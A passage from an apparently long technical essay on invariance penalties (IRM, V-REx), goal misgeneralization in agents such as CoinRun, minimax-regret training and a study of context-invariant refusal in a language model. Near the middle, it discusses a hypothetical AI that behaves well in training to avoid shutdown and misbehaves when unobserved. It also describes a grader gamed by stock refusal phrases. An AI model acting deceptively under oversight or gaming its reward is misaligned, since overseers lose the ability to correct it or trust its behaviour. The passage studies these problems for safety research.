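In their work on Pareto IRM, Chen and colleagues attributed much of IRMv1's trouble in deep networks to a conflict between its two terms. The expansion by Wang and colleagues shows one source of this conflict. The quantity $c_e=\mathbb E_e[XY]$ measures how well a feature predicts the label in environment $e$. When the model's reliance $\beta$ on the feature is small, the IRMv1 penalty is approximately $\beta^2$ times the average of $c_e^2$, which is large for any predictive feature, stable or not. In the original two-bit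 Colored-MNIST, this average is 0.25 for the digit and 0.5 for colour. The corresponding number for V-REx is the variance of $c_e$, which is 0 for the digit and 0.01 for colour.

IRMv1 therefore resists the digit from the start. For a model that uses only the digit, with weight $\beta$, the objective per environment is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\beta+\tfrac12\beta^2+\lambda\,\beta^2\big(\beta-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

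The global minimum is at $\beta=\tfrac12$ for every $\lambda$, but once $\lambda$ exceeds 16, a local minimum also appears closer to zero. For large $\lambda$, gradient descent converges to this local minimum whenever $\beta$ starts below about 0.25. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, the local minimum has a digit weight of about 0.0001, which is practically the zero predictor.

This is a good reason to start training with a weak penalty and strengthen it once the network has learned the digit, as the Colored-MNIST experiments do. Waiting too long is also risky, because a large network can memorize its data in the meantime. Wang and colleagues used no such warm-up in the MNIST runs, which may partly explain why IRM damaged the digit features early in training.

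Even when training avoids the zero predictor, a stronger penalty can remove useful signal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports an experiment in which Morgan Freeman's name was inserted into mostly positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into mostly negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, accuracy was 57.4% for ERM and 67.1% for IRM with $\lambda=100$. On unmodified reviews, accuracy fell from 75.9% with ERM to 71.6% with the same IRM penalty. Across all test reviews, accuracy was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRM with $\lambda=10$, and 70.4% for IRM with $\lambda=100$. A pretrained model already associates these names with other things, which may be why it is hard to remove their influence without removing something useful.

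### Invariance in language models

One argument prompted by large language models is that scale makes invariance penalties unnecessary, because a model that has seen every correlation in every environment does not need a special objective. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen described a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment, and said that some critical situations need more robustness than such training provides. Lopez-Paz treated the scale argument as the main objection to his own view and replied that new environments keep appearing, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution.

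His proposal tests for invariance when the model is used instead of during training. The environments are contexts for asking the same question, such as a profession, a framing or a language. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer, then answers from each of them and extracts what the answers have in common. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer. One could also fine-tune the model on the common answer.

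Lopez-Paz argued that this might succeed where IRM struggled because a language model can write out its reasoning, while a classifier outputs only a label, which reveals little about the features behind it. A sentence such as "I see water, so it is a waterbird" would expose the shortcut. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Because the contexts all come from one model, they cannot reveal an error that runs through its whole training corpus. He suggested using other models, retrieval or experiments to find such errors. He presented the procedure as a sketch and reported no experiments.

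## What do the failures imply for preventing goal misgeneralization?

Systems that act can also rely on spurious features. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

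They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere. A little variation is not always enough, however. In a maze game where agents had to find cheese, they kept using the upper right corner as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

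Shah and colleagues say that *goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits another goal, even though all its training feedback was correct. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a change of prompt, would make it do the task well. It has a goal if its behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, whether or not it has desires or represents the goal explicitly. The definition therefore also covers classifiers, such as their example of one that had to distinguish wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow.

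In terms of invariance, groups of training situations are the environments, the intended goal is the invariant feature, and the proxy goal is a spurious feature. Reaching the coin brings reward in every level, whereas reaching the end brings reward only if the coin is there. Langosco and colleagues suggested that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists IRM and V-REx among the methods for training under distribution shift, and describes V-REx as forcing a model to learn the invariant relationship. That description overstates what V-REx does even for classifiers, and agents raise further difficulties.

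### Proxies that never conflict with the goal

If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end behave identically in training. They earn the same reward, and any penalty computed from their actions and rewards is also the same. This holds for any learner and does not depend on theorems about classifiers. Splitting the levels into a thousand environments would not help, because the coin would be at the end in all of them.

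Watching the agent more closely does not help either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two internal models of the world can produce the same observed behaviour but lead to different decisions after an intervention changes the world. An observer can rule out a decision only if the observations prove that the agent would consider some alternative better.

When several proxies accompany reward, the closest result is from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who proved that exact IRM needs more environments than spurious features in their linear model. By analogy, designers would have to independently vary everything that reliably accompanies reward. The theorem does not cover agents, whose possible goals need not combine linearly, but there are certainly many such goals. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many facts about the world fixed, such as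 the absence of a major war. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user meeting her friends, and that keeps booking them during the pandemic when she would rather make a video call. They doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant kind of variation.

### When the intended goal earns full reward

Goal misgeneralization assumes correct feedback, so an agent that sees everything relevant is usually in the fully informative case, where the intended goal determines the reward. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for classifiers in this case, exact IRM and ERM have the same solution with unlimited data.

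A toy version of CoinRun shows why the penalty has nothing to add. Suppose a model predicts the reward for finishing at a given spot from two bits, $c$ for "the coin is here" and $w$ for "this is the end of the level". The true reward is $10c$. If the coin is always at the end, then $c=w$, and the prediction

$$a\,c+b\,w$$

is perfect whenever $a+b=10$. All these predictors have zero loss in every environment, so their IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are zero too. Neither penalty prefers $a=10$ to $b=10$. Now add a single run that ends at a coin in the middle of a level. Only $a=10$, $b=0$ still fits, and ordinary training finds it without a penalty.

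However, an agent only has to rank its options. With $a=6$ and $b=4$, it would still choose the coin over the end of the level and earn full reward, similar to how the cow classifier with weights $(1,\,0.9)$ makes no errors in training.

The penalty can also be zero for an agent that has not memorized anything. The V-REx penalty, for example, is zero if the agent earns the maximum reward in every environment. Shah and colleagues used about 100 million CoinRun levels, so memorization is unlikely to explain their agent's failure. The theorem of Wald and colleagues about interpolating classifiers therefore does not apply directly, although the penalty fails in the same way. Their remedy, imposing invariance on held-out data, would work in CoinRun only if some held-out levels had the coin somewhere other than the end of the level.

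Invariance can help more when the agent sees only part of the situation. If the coin is out of view, the agent's location gives some information about where the coin might be, and a penalty could detect that this information is more reliable in some environments than in others. The theory of partially informative features is then the better analogy. But removing location information would also remove a sensible reason to explore to the right.

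### Good behaviour in training, other behaviour elsewhere

Rosenfeld and colleagues also constructed a nonlinear classifier that acts like the invariant predictor on almost all training data and like ERM far from that data, yet incurs almost no penalty. Shah and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical AI system that pursues an undesired goal but knows its operators may shut it down if it behaves badly, so during training it acts exactly like a system with the intended goal.

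The step from the classifier to this system is an analogy. The classifier's behaviour changes with distance from the training data, whereas the system's would change when it judged that it could misbehave without being caught, which might happen in a situation that looks ordinary. Neither argument shows that training would produce a model that switches in this way. There was good reason to doubt it for the classifier, since no training example rewards building the switch. That reason is weaker for a system that can work out whether anyone is overseeing it.

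The parts of an agent can also generalize differently from one another. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An invariance penalty that improved only the agent's predictions about the world could therefore make goal misgeneralization more harmful.

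Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in CoinRun. Their agent had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the place the critic rated highest. Penalizing the critic's estimates might therefore not have corrected the actor.

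### Training on the worst levels

There are theorems about agents, but they concern a different objective. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal for the proxy goal but not for the true one. They prove in their first theorem that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can be almost optimal in training.

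Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and 2% of training levels are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy can lose reward on them. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore produce this policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing and the loss on each can exceed 0.5, the same policy can lose more than half the available reward.

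Their remedy is to minimize the largest *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the best reward achievable there. An adversary chooses the training levels to maximize this gap. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle have zero regret in every level. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum, its regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so under any mixture of levels in deployment.

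This guarantee applies directly to agents, but it does not come from invariance. The method resembles minimizing out-of-distribution risk, and the guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach the levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward there is correct. It doesn't help with conflicts that designers cannot simulate.

The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Training on a fixed mixture needed a share of about 10% to prevent misgeneralization in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method, which edits levels and is given the best achievable reward, was robust in all three games at every share above zero. Real training has to estimate that reward. With an estimate based on the highest reward seen so far, the same method did worse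 than the fixed mixture in a game about collecting keys to open chests, where an agent seldom reaches a high reward by chance.

### An invariance penalty on a language model

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried V-REx on a problem closer to current AI systems. A model may refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when a user puts it in a story. The researchers treated each way of posing a request as an environment. Some environments were multiple-choice or otherwise checkable by a rule. Others were open-ended, and a second language model graded those answers.

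V-REx can equalize the losses across environments by making the model worse in the better one. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on checkable prompts and 0.5 on open-ended ones. Raising the first loss slightly raises the average by half as much, but it also shrinks the variance, so the overall objective improves if the penalty weight is above 2.5. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed an anchored penalty, which treats the loss on checkable prompts as a fixed target and moves only the loss on open-ended prompts towards it.

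They trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table shows the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly.

| Method | Safety, familiar kinds of prompt | Safety, new kinds | Moral dilemmas, new kinds | Maths, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
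| GRPO and V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO and anchored penalty | 84.6% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

V-REx did little harm in maths, where a rule can check most answers. With a second training method, V-REx lowered the score on new prompts in maths, safety and moral dilemmas, while the anchored penalty helped on safety and moral dilemmas but not on maths.

The anchored penalty works because the designers specify in advance which environments to trust, information that the training data do not contain. The results are only partly about goal misgeneralization, because the grading model can reward bad answers, so the feedback is not always correct. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the grader with a rule that rewarded stock refusal phrases. GRPO alone learned to satisfy the rule but did badly according to a stricter judge, while the anchored version satisfied the rule and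 still behaved safely.

### Could ordinary training be enough?

The simplest response to these failures is to vary the training situations without adding a penalty. The CoinRun results support this, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* notes that IRM-type penalties often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. This approach depends on whether designers can think of the right variation, or whether the system can help them find it. Fortune (2023) reported on ACE, an algorithm from the British startup Aligned AI that forms two hypotheses about its objective and checks which better fits new data. In CoinRun it needed 50 examples with the coin in different places. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and asking a person when their outputs differ, though they warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious.

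Another reply is that training might favour the intended goal even where the data do not determine it, perhaps because that goal is simpler. The evidence is mixed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on two different goals in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents' preferences were coherent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

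Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent pursues therefore depends on details of the setup unrelated to what the designer wants, though it may still be predictable. Brown and Young built a model with only a few parameters that forecasts an agent's preferences from its training history, including for kinds of training they had not used to fit it. If such forecasts also worked for large systems, designers could choose a training sequence that favours the intended goal, but so far they cover only agents choosing between coloured shapes.

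Pretraining might help, because a model trained on a wide range of text already has a concept of what people want, but this does not guarantee that the model will use it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, ten examples of dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Gopher is far weaker than current models, which would be unlikely to make this mistake. Brown and Young also found that agents kept valuing features from their first goal after training on a second goal that did not involve those features. If the same holds for language models, later training may fail to remove either a bad proxy or a good value acquired in pretraining.

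The last reply is that approximate invariance may be enough. Parulekar and colleagues proved that, for linear models, predictors that are nearly invariant in training remain so in most new environments from the same collection. For an agent, the effect depends on where the small errors fall. A policy whose errors are small only on average can still ignore the coin in the rare levels where it matters, as in the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Approximation does little harm when the errors are small in every level, as their second theorem requires.

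The essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes a similar disagreement. One researcher hoped that, even if nobody can control a trained system's goals precisely, it might be easy to shape them coarsely, for example towards cooperation or a low tolerance for risk. The essay responds that the core problem is the lack of any formal connection between the training objective and the one the system ends up with, so there is little basis for guaranteeing even coarse properties.
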